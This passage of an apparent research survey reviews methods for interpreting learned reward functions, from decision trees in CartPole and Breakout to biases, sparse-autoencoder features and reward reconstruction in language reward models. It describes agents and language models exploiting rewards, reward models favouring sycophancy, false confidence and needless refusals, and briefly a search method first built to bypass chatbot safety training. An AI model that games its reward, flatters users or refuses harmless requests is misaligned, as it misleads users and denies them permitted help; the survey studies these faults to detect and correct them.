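The trees were more useful for finding mistakes. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright and must also stay on a short track. In the clips used for training, the pole nearly always fell long before the cart reached the end of the track, and the learned tree barely used the cart's position. Agents trained on its hard reward scored a perfect 200 when they started in the middle of the track. When they started at the edge, they scored 7.7, compared with 172 for agents trained on the true reward. A neural network had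 the same flaw, but only the tree's flaw was visible before any agent had been trained.

In Breakout, the learned tree gave reward at every moment when many bricks were missing, whereas the true reward comes only when a brick breaks. This turns a sparse reward into a dense one that tracks progress. It is not potential shaping, though, because the agent keeps collecting the reward without breaking any more bricks.

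### Explaining a reward by example

Trees need short lists of questions, which are hard to find for complex behaviour. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) instead explains a reward function through pairs of examples. The method takes part of an agent's run, generates an alternative from the same starting point, and shows the average reward for each. If a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving toward the next lane, a user can guess that the reward function penalizes swerving. A search algorithm looks for short, plausible and varied pairs that begin at an important moment and in which similar behaviour gets very different rewards.

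Wehner and colleagues tested this on one reward, learned from demonstrations in a grid where the agent rescues people from a burning building. A small neural network stood in for the human user. It was trained on 800 pairs and then predicted the rewards for new ones, and its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards. The correlation may be low partly because the network received 46 hand-picked features instead of the full runs. But they also describe the learned reward as noisy, often differing between situations that look alike, and no choice of examples can make such a reward simple.

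### From small environments to larger ones

Small environments are good for showing that a kind of error can happen, because the researchers know the true reward and can draw the learned one. They are much less informative about how complicated a reward for human wishes would be, because the designers chose true rewards that fit in a line or two of code, and a program made the comparisons in nearly all of these studies. Only Bewley and Lecue inspected rewards learned from people's choices.

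The methods also become harder to use as the task grows. Kalra and Brown could explain each question in a four-leaf tree that distinguished the digits 0 to 3. For the digits 0 to 9, they used a tree four questions deep, with 16 leaves, and found it hard to explain how the tree sorted the images. McKinney and colleagues warn that remedies found in small experiments, such as averaging several reward networks, may not work at a larger scale.

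## Scores that language reward models give across possible answers

A language model has too many possible answers for researchers to plot the reward for each one, as they can for the squares of a ten-by-ten grid. But anyone who has the reward model can use it to score a text. Some researchers have scored huge numbers of very short answers to see how the scores are distributed. Others change one feature of an ordinary answer, such as its length, to see how the score changes. There is usually no true reward to check against, so researchers compare the scores with people's judgments or with facts such as the right answer to a sum.

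### A score for every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, such as a word, part of a word, an emoji or a scrap of computer code. Reward models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma 2 have about 256,000. Nine of the ten models were in the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model there with 2 billion parameters.

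Even two reward models from the same developer gave very different results. GRM-Gemma2-2B gave its highest scores to "love", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" (the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own). GRM-Llama3.2-3B scored "freedom" highest, with "opportunity" and "discovery" near the top. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to scraps of code such as ".assertFalse".

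The spread of the scores has a common shape, which skewness measures:

skewness = average of ((score - mean) / standard deviation)³

A symmetrical set of scores has a skewness of 0. If nine answers score 0 and one scores 10, the skewness is about 2.7. Adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive number doesn't change the skewness, so it doesn't depend on the offset and scale that comparisons leave undetermined. The mean does depend on them, which is why the means in the table differ so much.

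| Reward model | Mean score | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B, version 0.2 | -9.27 | 0.07 |
| QRM Gemma 2 27B | 1.88 | 0.44 |
| GRM Llama 3 8B | -14.24 | 0.50 |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B, first version | -30.42 | 0.88 |
| ArmoRM Llama 3 8B | 0.03 | 1.06 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.2 | -18.70 | 1.12 |
| QRM Llama 3.1 8B | 16.61 | 1.13 |
| GRM Gemma 2 2B | -5.28 | 1.46 |
| GRM Llama 3.2 3B | -6.78 | 1.67 |
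| URM Llama 3.1 8B | -0.14 | 1.76 |

The skewness is always positive, so most tokens score low and a few score far above the rest. In GRM-Llama3.2-3B, "freedom" is about six standard deviations above the mean, while ".assertFalse" is only about three below. Christian and colleagues suggest that this shape may suit RLHF, which pushes a language model toward the highest scores. But every token has equal weight in the skewness, and most tokens are fragments that no chatbot would give as an answer. Skewness is therefore a poor guide to reward variance, which depends on the answers the policy is likely to write. The amount of skew can also change a lot between two versions of one model, as it does between the Skywork Gemma models.

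### How the wording of the question changes the scores

Christian and colleagues compared the scores with experts' ratings of words from very negative to very positive. When the question asked for "the greatest thing ever", positive words scored higher, as they should. In eight of the ten reward models, the score also rose faster with positivity among positive words than among negative ones. This was true of nine models when the question asked for "the best thing ever".

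When the question asked for "the worst thing ever", negative words scored higher, and on average the slope was steeper among them. This reversal appeared in only five of the ten models. In both cases, scores differed more among suitable answers than among unsuitable ones. Christian and colleagues compare this to framing effects in people. They suggest that asking raters for the better answer instead of the worse one may leave reward models insensitive to differences between harmful answers, but they did not test this. Under the Bradley-Terry model, picking the better of two answers gives the same information as picking the worse, so the wording could matter only if it changes which answers raters pick.

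Many tokens scored low as answers to both the "best" and the "worst" question, which makes sense for scraps of code. A few scored high on both, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", so the ranking for one question was not simply the reverse of the other. The score seems to combine how well a word fits the question with how acceptable it is as a reply to any question.

### Common words and names of groups

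Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. The effect was statistically significant in ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". But positive words are more common in English, and when Christian and colleagues accounted for this, the counts changed to two, five and eight. The effect is therefore well supported for "worst" but much less so for "best" and "greatest". They suspect it comes from the base model, the language model that a reward model is built from, because base models learn to predict which words are likely.

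The words "blacks" and "homosexuals" were among the lowest-scoring answers to the "greatest thing" question. A search for short answers with very low scores also found "Jews", for both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. A low score for a group's name is desirable when the question is about the worst thing ever, so these results could come from a general penalty for mentioning certain groups. Such a penalty would still treat harmless mentions as bad. Christian and colleagues think group names appear too often in the rejected answers used for training, a problem already known from hate-speech filters, but they did not check the training data.

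### Comparison with a crowd's rankings

A low score for a group's name is more informative if people would have ranked it higher. For a human baseline, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items, which can be things, people or ideas, and pick the one they rank higher. The data covered 7,530 items and 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users. The reward models scored the same items as answers to a similar question.

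Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between a reward model and the crowd was 0.29, which, if there are no ties, means they put about 65% of pairs in the same order. The average between two reward models was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first.

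The crowd ranked "Universe" first, while the reward models ranked it 320th on average. "Black people" ranked about 203rd for the crowd and 6,591st on average for the models. Agreement was weaker for the last 100 items on the crowd's list (0.08) than for the first 100 (0.19). The crowd ranked the Holocaust last, but most models ranked it much higher.

The crowd is not a representative sample, and its members saw pictures and answered a looser question, so a gap between its ranking and a reward model's does not always mean the reward model is wrong. Differences between the reward models are harder to explain this way, because all ten received the same question.

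### Longer answers

Scoring every possible answer is impractical when answers are longer than one token, so Christian and colleagues used a search method first developed to bypass chatbots' safety training. It starts with a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps one for another that raises or lowers the score.

For GRM-Gemma2-2B, the best single token scored about 4.6, but the search found a three-token answer, "LIFE" with formatting marks around it, that scored 9.4. When longer answers were allowed, it found one that scored 9.7 and ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Few people would choose this over a plain sentence. The policy doesn't normally write anything like this ungrammatical text, and the KL penalty discourages it from starting to. Strings of code again scored lowest, and answers saying that the matter is subjective scored high whether the question was about the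 best or the worst thing.

These searches covered one reward model and did not formally test the effects of framing or word frequency. Reward models normally score whole replies and may have been trained on few one-word answers. One-word answers are most useful for showing what a network does when its training data contain little relevant to a question.

### Values inherited from the base model

The two GRM reward models that disagreed about "love" and "freedom" were trained on the same comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traced the difference to the base models. The researchers tested the ten reward models again, using 54 versions of the question and a psychologists' list of words for "agency" (such as success, ability and freedom) and "communion" (such as love, family and friendship).

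For positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for negative questions. The differences were medium-sized. Both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

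The same split appeared in the probabilities that the base models themselves give to these words, even before any training on instructions. Christian and colleagues also described the difference between two language models as a reward. When training includes a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by an amount that grows exponentially with its score. Working backwards, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities is, up to a scale and an offset, the reward that would turn one model into the other. Very rare tokens can have huge ratios, so they weighted each one:

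weighted score = (p + q) / 2 × (ln q - ln p)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the first and second models give to a token. If they are 10% and 40%, the score is 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.35. If the probabilities are one in a billion and one in a million, their ratio is much larger but the score is nearly zero. For the change from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model, the highest-scoring token was "Freedom", and the lowest, apart from a formatting mark, was "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters.

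To test how far human comparisons can remove this difference, researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. The gap became small only with about 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000. The GRM models still had a large gap after more than 630,000, but their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its leanings.

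Theory predicts that a network's starting weights can determine scores that human comparisons do not, and these experiments show this happening. They do not show that either family is wrong, because there is no correct answer to whether love or freedom is greater. A developer who switches base models may change what the reward favours even if the human judgments stay the same.

### Intended and unintended features of whole answers

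Researchers had already noticed unwanted patterns in the scores of ordinary, full-length answers, the best known being a bias toward long answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues, which found that reward models often give long answers high scores whether or not they are helpful. According to the 2025 paper by Christian and colleagues, early work blamed reward models for the wordiness of chatbots, and the bias appeared even after researchers had balanced the training data for length.

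Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, measured many features at once. They took 160,800 pairs of conversations from a public dataset by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which people had chosen the more helpful or harmless one. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each conversation for 19 features. Two were intended, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, were not. They then fitted

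score = constant for the prompt + sum of β over the features present + error

β estimates how many points a feature adds when the others stay the same. They did this for two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, only one of which had learned from the Anthropic data. Harmlessness was worth -0.85 points in the model without that data and 2.09 in the model with it. Eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on human choices therefore moved the score toward what people had asked for, but an eloquent answer still earned well over a third as much extra as a harmless one.

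The trained reward model still disagreed with the human choice in 26% of pairs, compared with 43% for the untrained one. Some of these disagreements may not be the reward model's mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo could not tell the two conversations apart on helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs, and it often disagreed with the human labels in the rest. But two language models may share the same bias, so their agreement doesn't prove the people wrong. Rewording a sample of the pairs without changing their meaning lowered the reward model's agreement with people by 3 points, and changes in how positive the text sounded made errors slightly more likely.

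### Changing one feature at a time

A regression may not separate the effects of features that usually occur together. To separate them, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025). They made 100 pairs of answers for each of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness) and collected three human judgments per pair. They tested three chatbots used as judges and four reward models trained on the same public comparisons.

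The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. For list formatting, the models scored the list higher in 89.5% of pairs, but they disagreed with people only about 15% of the time because people liked lists too. A reward model's strong response to a superficial feature can therefore reflect what people like.

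The training data partly explain why reward models favor jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of 2,500 comparisons and found that when only one of the two answers used jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. A reward model can therefore lower its loss by giving jargon a small bonus. If people liked those answers for other reasons, the bonus is a mistake when two answers differ only in jargon. The simulated feeding robot's reward failed similarly, because it relied on a pattern that held in nearly all the training clips.

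Researchers had to think of each of these features before testing it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates part of the search by proposing explanations for a reward model's choices and testing them on altered answers. From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, it identified six suspected biases, including ones toward needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

### Biases in stronger reward models

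In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether such problems remain in better reward models. Four of the five models they tested were at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The fifth was an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small network that the reward models in *SEAL* also use.

The length test used school mathematics problems. Each had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477. A reward model should score both correct answers above the wrong one, regardless of length. Another test added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. The test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, took questions that the reward model got right on its own and added a wrong suggestion from the user.

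| Reward model | Correct answer beats wrong one, short | Correct answer beats wrong one, padded | Loss of accuracy when the correct answer is hedged | Agrees with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
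| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

The older model did no better than chance on the short answers, but picked the correct one 84% of the time once it was padded, so it was mostly responding to length. Developers chose the newer models' training data to stop them from rewarding length, and these models now score a correct answer below a wrong one more often when the correct answer is padded than when it is short. A penalty for padding is reasonable, but it should not outweigh correctness.

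The reward model penalized hedging whether or not it could answer the question correctly. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain correct answer above the hedged one in 99.7% of the questions it got right and 98.6% of those it got wrong. A language model trained on these scores would be rewarded for sounding certain even when it is uncertain.

Sensitivity to answer order was one of two further biases that had not been reported in reward models before. In multiple-choice questions, moving the correct option changed every model's accuracy, though sometimes by only a point or two. In lists written as ordinary text, the older model favoured the last option and the newer ones favoured the first.

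The other new bias was a response to the style of particular language models. For 4,800 answers, Fein and colleagues calculated how likely each of ten language models was to write the text, compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the reward models' scores. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. The largest was 0.37, between the scores of Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which would account for about 14% of the variation in the ranking of scores. This evidence is weaker than that from the other tests because Fein and colleagues did not hold the quality of the answers constant, and text resembling one model's output may also be better text.

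### A correction after training, and where it fails

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases without retraining. For length, they averaged the reward model's internal state over padded answers, subtracted the average over short ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p in the network's internal state, and they removed part of it from the state h of each new answer before computing the score:

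corrected state = h - α(p · h)p

Here p · h measures how strongly the answer shows the feature, and α sets how much of the feature to remove (1 removes all of it). If the final layer computes the score as w · h plus a constant, the correction subtracts α(p · h)(w · p) from the score. An answer that shows the feature loses points in proportion to both how strongly it shows the feature and how much the reward model rewards it. If the model penalizes the feature, w · p is negative and the answer gains points.

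Removing the length direction raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded answers from 56.2% to 75.5% without lowering it on short ones. The equivalent correction for hedging reduced the average loss of accuracy from 22.6 points to nearly zero. Applying several corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. In a best-of-N test with 64 answers per mathematics problem, the length correction raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

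How strongly to remove the confidence directions depends on the reward model. In one test, Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer, and checked whether the model favoured high confidence more on questions it could answer. Fully removing the directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B, where the directions apparently held useful information.

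Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and answer order "low-complexity" biases because removing a few directions reduces them, although the correction for answer order did little in some models. They call sycophancy and model style "high-complexity". On mathematics questions, correcting for sycophancy in AllenAI-Llama-8B raised its agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%. It also lowered agreement with correct suggestions from 96.3% to 27.6% on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong. Agreeing with the user is sometimes right, so the network has no separate agreement component that can be safely removed.

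Correcting biases one at a time can also worsen other flaws. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a length penalty during RLHF shortened answers as intended, but also made them more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

### How complicated the scores are

A reward model can have many biases and still be right most of the time. Skywork-Llama-8B, which shows every bias in the tests by Fein and colleagues, picked the best answer 89.4% of the time on RewardBench 2. Its scores broadly match people's preferences but also contain many smaller, unintended patterns. Some of these patterns can be removed with little effect on the match, so they add unnecessary complexity. Sycophancy is harder to remove, and a preference for list formatting belongs in the reward where people share it.

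The number of known biases does not measure how complex a reward function is, because it depends on how many features researchers have thought to test. These features also overlap, so their effects cannot simply be added up. A complicated reward function may also be correct, since a proof, a poem and medical advice are good for different reasons. Tests that change one feature detect patterns that people can name, but they cannot show how much of the remaining variation in scores is sound judgment, noise or something nobody has described.

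All the reward models in these tests were open models that anyone can download. Most had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest had 27 billion. The companies behind the most widely used chatbots seldom let outsiders score text with their reward models. OpenAI's account of why ChatGPT mentioned goblins so often is a rare look at one of these companies' reward signals. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

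## Internal structure of language reward models

Researchers can test whether a reward model responds to a feature of an answer by changing only that feature, but they have to think of the feature first. When the model's weights are public, they can also examine the numbers the network uses to compute its score. The score would be much easier to check if they could trace it to a few understandable features, such as "refuses a dangerous request" or "contains a calculation".

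### A weighted sum at the end of a large network

The final layer of a language reward model computes the score from the network's internal state, or hidden state, at the last token:

score = w · h + b

In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the hidden state h is a list of 4,096 numbers, w is a list of 4,096 fixed weights and b is a constant. Every tool in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, is based on the formula that combines h, w and b (Nadaf, 2026).

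The score also splits into contributions from each layer. The network has 32 layers, and each contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP step, which processes the result. Both steps add their output to the hidden state, so

score = w · (starting state) + sum of w · (output of each of the 64 steps) + b

If the last MLP step adds 2 points to a good answer's score and subtracts 1 point from a bad answer's, it contributes 3 points to the gap between them. This way of splitting the gap into contributions is exact if we hold fixed the factor by which the network rescales h just before the last layer.

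Every reward model of this kind therefore computes its score as a weighted sum, but only this final step is simple. A highly nonlinear network computes the 4,096 numbers that go into the sum, and none of them has to be interpretable. If the network's lower layers computed whether a proof was valid and passed the result on as one number, the final sum would look trivial even though the full scoring rule was complex.

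### Where the preference appears

Nadaf applied the formula to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, using about 695 answer pairs for each. Multiplying the hidden state after each layer by w gives a provisional score at that depth. The table shows how far through the network the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers first reaches half its final size, with the standard deviation across pairs.

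| Quality compared | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 90% ± 13 | 73% ± 26 |
| Safety | 90% ± 11 | 78% ± 22 |
| Correctness | 91% ± 11 | 64% ± 34 |
| Verbosity | 93% ± 6 | 68% ± 24 |

The preference appears late in Skywork, and earlier and less predictably in ArmoRM. Nadaf attributes the difference to ArmoRM's design, which combines 19 separate scores. A network may compute the preference before it appears in this measurement, because training fits w to the final hidden state, and earlier layers may hold the same information in a form that w does not detect. A reward model described below uses only the first half of a Llama network and still scores well.

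### Contribution and cause

In both models, the last MLP step is nearly always among the ten largest contributors to the gap. To test whether large contributors also cause the preference, Nadaf ran the preferred answer through the network, replaced one step's output with that step's output for the rejected answer, and measured the change in score. The test covered only one pair per model for each of three qualities (helpfulness, safety and correctness), because a full run takes about half an hour.

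A step's contribution to the score did not predict its causal effect. Across the 64 steps, the rank correlation between the two averaged -0.26 in Skywork and -0.03 in ArmoRM. For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP step contributed the most, at 5.6 points, but replacing the outputs of the late MLP steps barely changed the score. Replacing the output of the first MLP step changed it by 30.3 points.

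Nadaf attributes the result to parallel paths in the network that compensate when a late step changes. This cannot explain the result for the last MLP step, which has no later layer to compensate for it. Replacing its output at the final token should change the score by roughly its contribution to the gap. The effect may be missing because the software copies outputs position by position from the start of the text, which misaligns the final tokens when the answers differ in length. The 30-point change is also suspicious, since the average gap between Skywork's preferred and rejected answers on helpfulness is only 6.4 points. The replacement may have put the network in a state that no real text produces. In a nonlinear network, a step's contribution to the gap is not the same as its causal effect, but six pairs tested this way are weak evidence about which steps matter.

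### Adding a concept to the hidden state

Nadaf also looked for directions in the hidden state that correspond to six concepts, including agreement, verbosity and confidence, by comparing pairs of texts that differ in that concept. Adding more of a direction to Skywork's hidden state raised the score almost linearly, by 1.00 point per unit for agreement and 0.71 for hedging. In ArmoRM, the slopes were below 0.01, mostly because its scores are on a much smaller scale. Adding one unit of the helpfulness direction changes the score by about 13% of the average helpfulness gap in Skywork and 10% in ArmoRM.

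The straight lines may be weak evidence about the rest of the network. For all six concepts in Skywork, the slope is about 2.9 times the cosine between the concept's direction and w, a measure of how closely the two align. The final linear layer alone would produce this pattern if the direction were added just before it.

The labels are also doubtful, because the confidence and hedging directions both raise Skywork's score even though confidence and hedging are near opposites. When Nadaf compared confident and hedged answers directly, Skywork scored the confident ones lower. That comparison used two pairs, and the tests for other biases used between one and three, which is too few to establish whether the labels are right.

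### Sparse autoencoders

Nadaf chose the six concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a long list of features from the hidden states themselves. Each entry in a hidden state usually plays a part in many concepts, which makes it hard to read. The autoencoder rewrites the whole state as a sum of a few features:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ... + constant

Each feature has a fixed direction, d, and a strength, z, which is zero for most features on any one text. Training makes the sum as close as possible to the original state. A person or a language model then reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and gives it a label. Substituting the sum into the formula for the score gives

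score ≈ z₁(w · d₁) + z₂(w · d₂) + ... + constant

Suppose an answer has a strength of 3 on a "refusal" feature that adds 0.5 points per unit, and a strength of 2 on a "repetition" feature that subtracts 0.4 points per unit. Together, these features add 1.5 - 0.8 = 0.7 points to the score.

In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) studied a reward model built from GPT-J, an older language model. They extracted roughly 32,000 features at each of six layers and measured how the score changed when they removed influential ones. Removing a feature for "I don't know" raised one answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the score for web addresses or raised it when the answer told the user "You're right".

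These features explained only part of the differences in score. An answer containing a made-up web address scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris, and removing the five most influential features for parts of web addresses did not eliminate the difference. The autoencoders also fitted later layers worse. The penalty for web addresses probably came from the training data. A reader of the post counted 940 comparisons in which only the rejected answer contained "https://", and 199 in which only the preferred answer did.

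### A reward model built from features

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model, SARM, whose score is a weighted sum of such features, instead of explaining an existing score. They first trained an autoencoder on hidden states from halfway through a Llama 3 model. Then they discarded the later layers, froze the part of the autoencoder that computes the features, and trained the earlier layers and the feature weights on human comparisons. The version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer.

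GPT-4o labelled each feature based on texts that activated it. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and one with a negative weight responds to harmful advice. The ten listed weights are between 0.00035 and 0.0009 in absolute value, so none dominates, although a feature's effect also depends on how strongly it activates. Some labels are imprecise. For example, the feature labelled "ethical considerations" also responds to "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask."

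Building the score from features did not reduce accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Skywork model, although newer reward models score higher than both. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the pretrained features with a layer of the same size that started from random weights, the score fell to 68.4, so the pretrained features helped, but most of the accuracy did not depend on them. In a smaller version, reducing the active features from 240 to 48 lowered the score only from 62.9 to 62.0.

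Changing the weight of a safety feature raised the scores of good answers to safety questions and left the scores of other answers almost unchanged. A change in weight can't affect answers on which the feature is inactive, so the result mainly shows that the feature is active where it should be.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used still fewer features, for narrower tasks. The researchers left a language model unchanged and selected 128 features that were more often active in good answers and 128 that were more often active in bad ones. A small network then computed a score from how strongly the hidden state pointed along the directions of these 256 features. Trained on about 1,000 examples per task, SparseRM was the most accurate on truthfulness of the reward models compared, and better than most on two safety datasets. A few hundred directions may therefore be enough for a narrow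 judgment. But the small network can combine them in complicated ways, so the score is no longer a simple sum of their contributions.

### Features related to safety

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, searched for the features that matter for judgments about safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons, mostly about safety, and learned 16,384 features from each model. They ranked the features by how differently each responded to chosen and rejected answers, then had GPT-4o rate how relevant the top ones were to safety. Thirty-two received the highest rating.

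To test these features, the researchers used them to find the comparisons in which the chosen answer was most clearly safer. They then reversed the human choices in those comparisons and trained new reward models.

| Change to the training data (1-billion-parameter model) | Safety accuracy | Chat accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| Reverse 5% of choices at random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
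| Reverse 5% selected by the features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

The features identify comparisons that teach a reward model about safety. The 32 features do not capture everything relevant, since selecting comparisons with 64 features lowered safety accuracy further, to 65.7%. Using the features to clean the data, by removing the 4% of comparisons they ranked lowest, raised safety accuracy to 94.2%.

In a smaller experiment, Shi and colleagues directly tested how a feature for refusing harmful requests affects the score. When they multiplied the feature's strength by five, the scores of chosen answers rose by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety comparisons, but by only 0.02 points in 20 ordinary chat comparisons.

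A feature's label can still be misleading. GPT-4o described one feature as promoting respect, consent and safety, yet the researchers list it among the features more active in rejected answers. The feature may respond to needless refusals as well as proper ones, since one of its examples is a refusal to give video game tips.

Other features are useful on ordinary answers but unreliable when the wording changes. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes edits that reverse a reward model's preference, such as replacing words with synonyms or adding a warning that a correct answer may be misleading. These edits activated a distinct set of sparse features but were barely detectable in the raw hidden states. A warning changes what an answer tells the reader, so not every reversal is clearly an error.

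### Separate scores for separate objectives

Another way to make a reward readable is to choose its ingredients in advance. ArmoRM has 19 outputs, each trained to predict ratings for one objective, such as helpfulness or verbosity. A second network reads the prompt and decides how much weight each objective should get:

score = g₁ × (score for objective 1) + ... + g₁₉ × (score for objective 19)

The weights g add up to 1, and the model also corrects for bias. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.2 for brevity, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8. If a prompt gives correctness a weight of 0.8 and brevity 0.2, the first answer wins by 0.76 to 0.64. With equal weights, the second wins by 0.70 to 0.55. A user can see which objective decided the result, which isn't possible with a single score.

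This more readable design requires people or programs to rate each answer on many scales instead of choosing between two answers. It makes the last step easier to read, but it does not explain the separate scores or correct any bias in them. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a helpfulness score is still a single number computed from an opaque hidden state.

The weights also make it harder to describe the model with one rule. Because they depend only on the prompt, the model scores any two answers to the same prompt with the same weighted sum of the hidden state. The coefficients of that sum change from prompt to prompt, but Nadaf's analysis replaced all these sums with an average of the 19 objectives.

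### Recovering a reward from a trained language model

All these methods need access to the reward model, which companies rarely provide. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead reconstructs a reward from a language model's behaviour before and after RLHF. It uses the relation that Christian and colleagues applied to base models, in which an answer's reward depends on how much more likely one model is to write it than the other.

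To estimate this reward, they trained a network to identify which of five answers came from the trained model, with the other four coming from the original model. This method, like human comparisons, leaves the offset for each prompt undetermined.

The method was tested on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and actual rewards ranged from 0.81 for ArmoRM to 0.89, and the two rewards ranked about one in seven pairs of answers differently. A new language model trained on the reconstructed reward still behaved similarly to one trained on the actual reward. When GPT-4 compared their answers, it preferred the new model's 46% to 49% of the time.

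Beigi and colleagues then split the reconstructed reward into sparse features and looked for those that contributed unusually many points in a set of answers known to exploit the reward. They found 22 such features for excessive length and 19 for excessive caution. Based on GPT-4o's descriptions, the length features fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and padded lists. Training against the suspect features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

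Readable features can therefore be precise enough to correct a known fault. But the method needs about 100 to 500 examples of the fault, so it is less suited to finding unsuspected faults. The method also describes the reward that best explains a language model's behaviour, which may differ from the reward used in training, especially for answers that neither version of the model writes.

### How much of the score readable features explain

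The learned reward for a single answer can depend on just a few hundred active features, but there is no evidence yet that a few readable features can describe the whole reward function. Different answers activate different features, and SARM has 65,536 feature weights. For comparison, the decision tree that Bewley and colleagues learned for a simulated aircraft had 17 leaves.

None of these studies measured what share of a reward model's score comes from features with reliable labels. Zhang and colleagues did not count how many of SARM's features have a clear meaning. Nadaf proposes measuring how much of the variation in scores the most important features explain, but has not yet done so. Riggs and Brinkmann removed features that explained only part of the score differences, even in short examples chosen to show the features' effects.

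Some of the unexplained part comes from the autoencoder's errors, which can be small relative to the hidden state but still change the score substantially. For example, if a hidden state has a length of 10 and the autoencoder's reconstruction is off by a distance of 2, the squared error is 4% of the hidden state's squared length, which is the usual measure. But if w has a length of 1 and the error points along it, the score is off by 2 points, which could reverse a close comparison. Beigi and colleagues reduce this problem by also penalizing errors in the score when they train the autoencoder. SARM avoids it by computing the score directly from the features, but it is therefore a new reward model rather than an explanation of an existing one.

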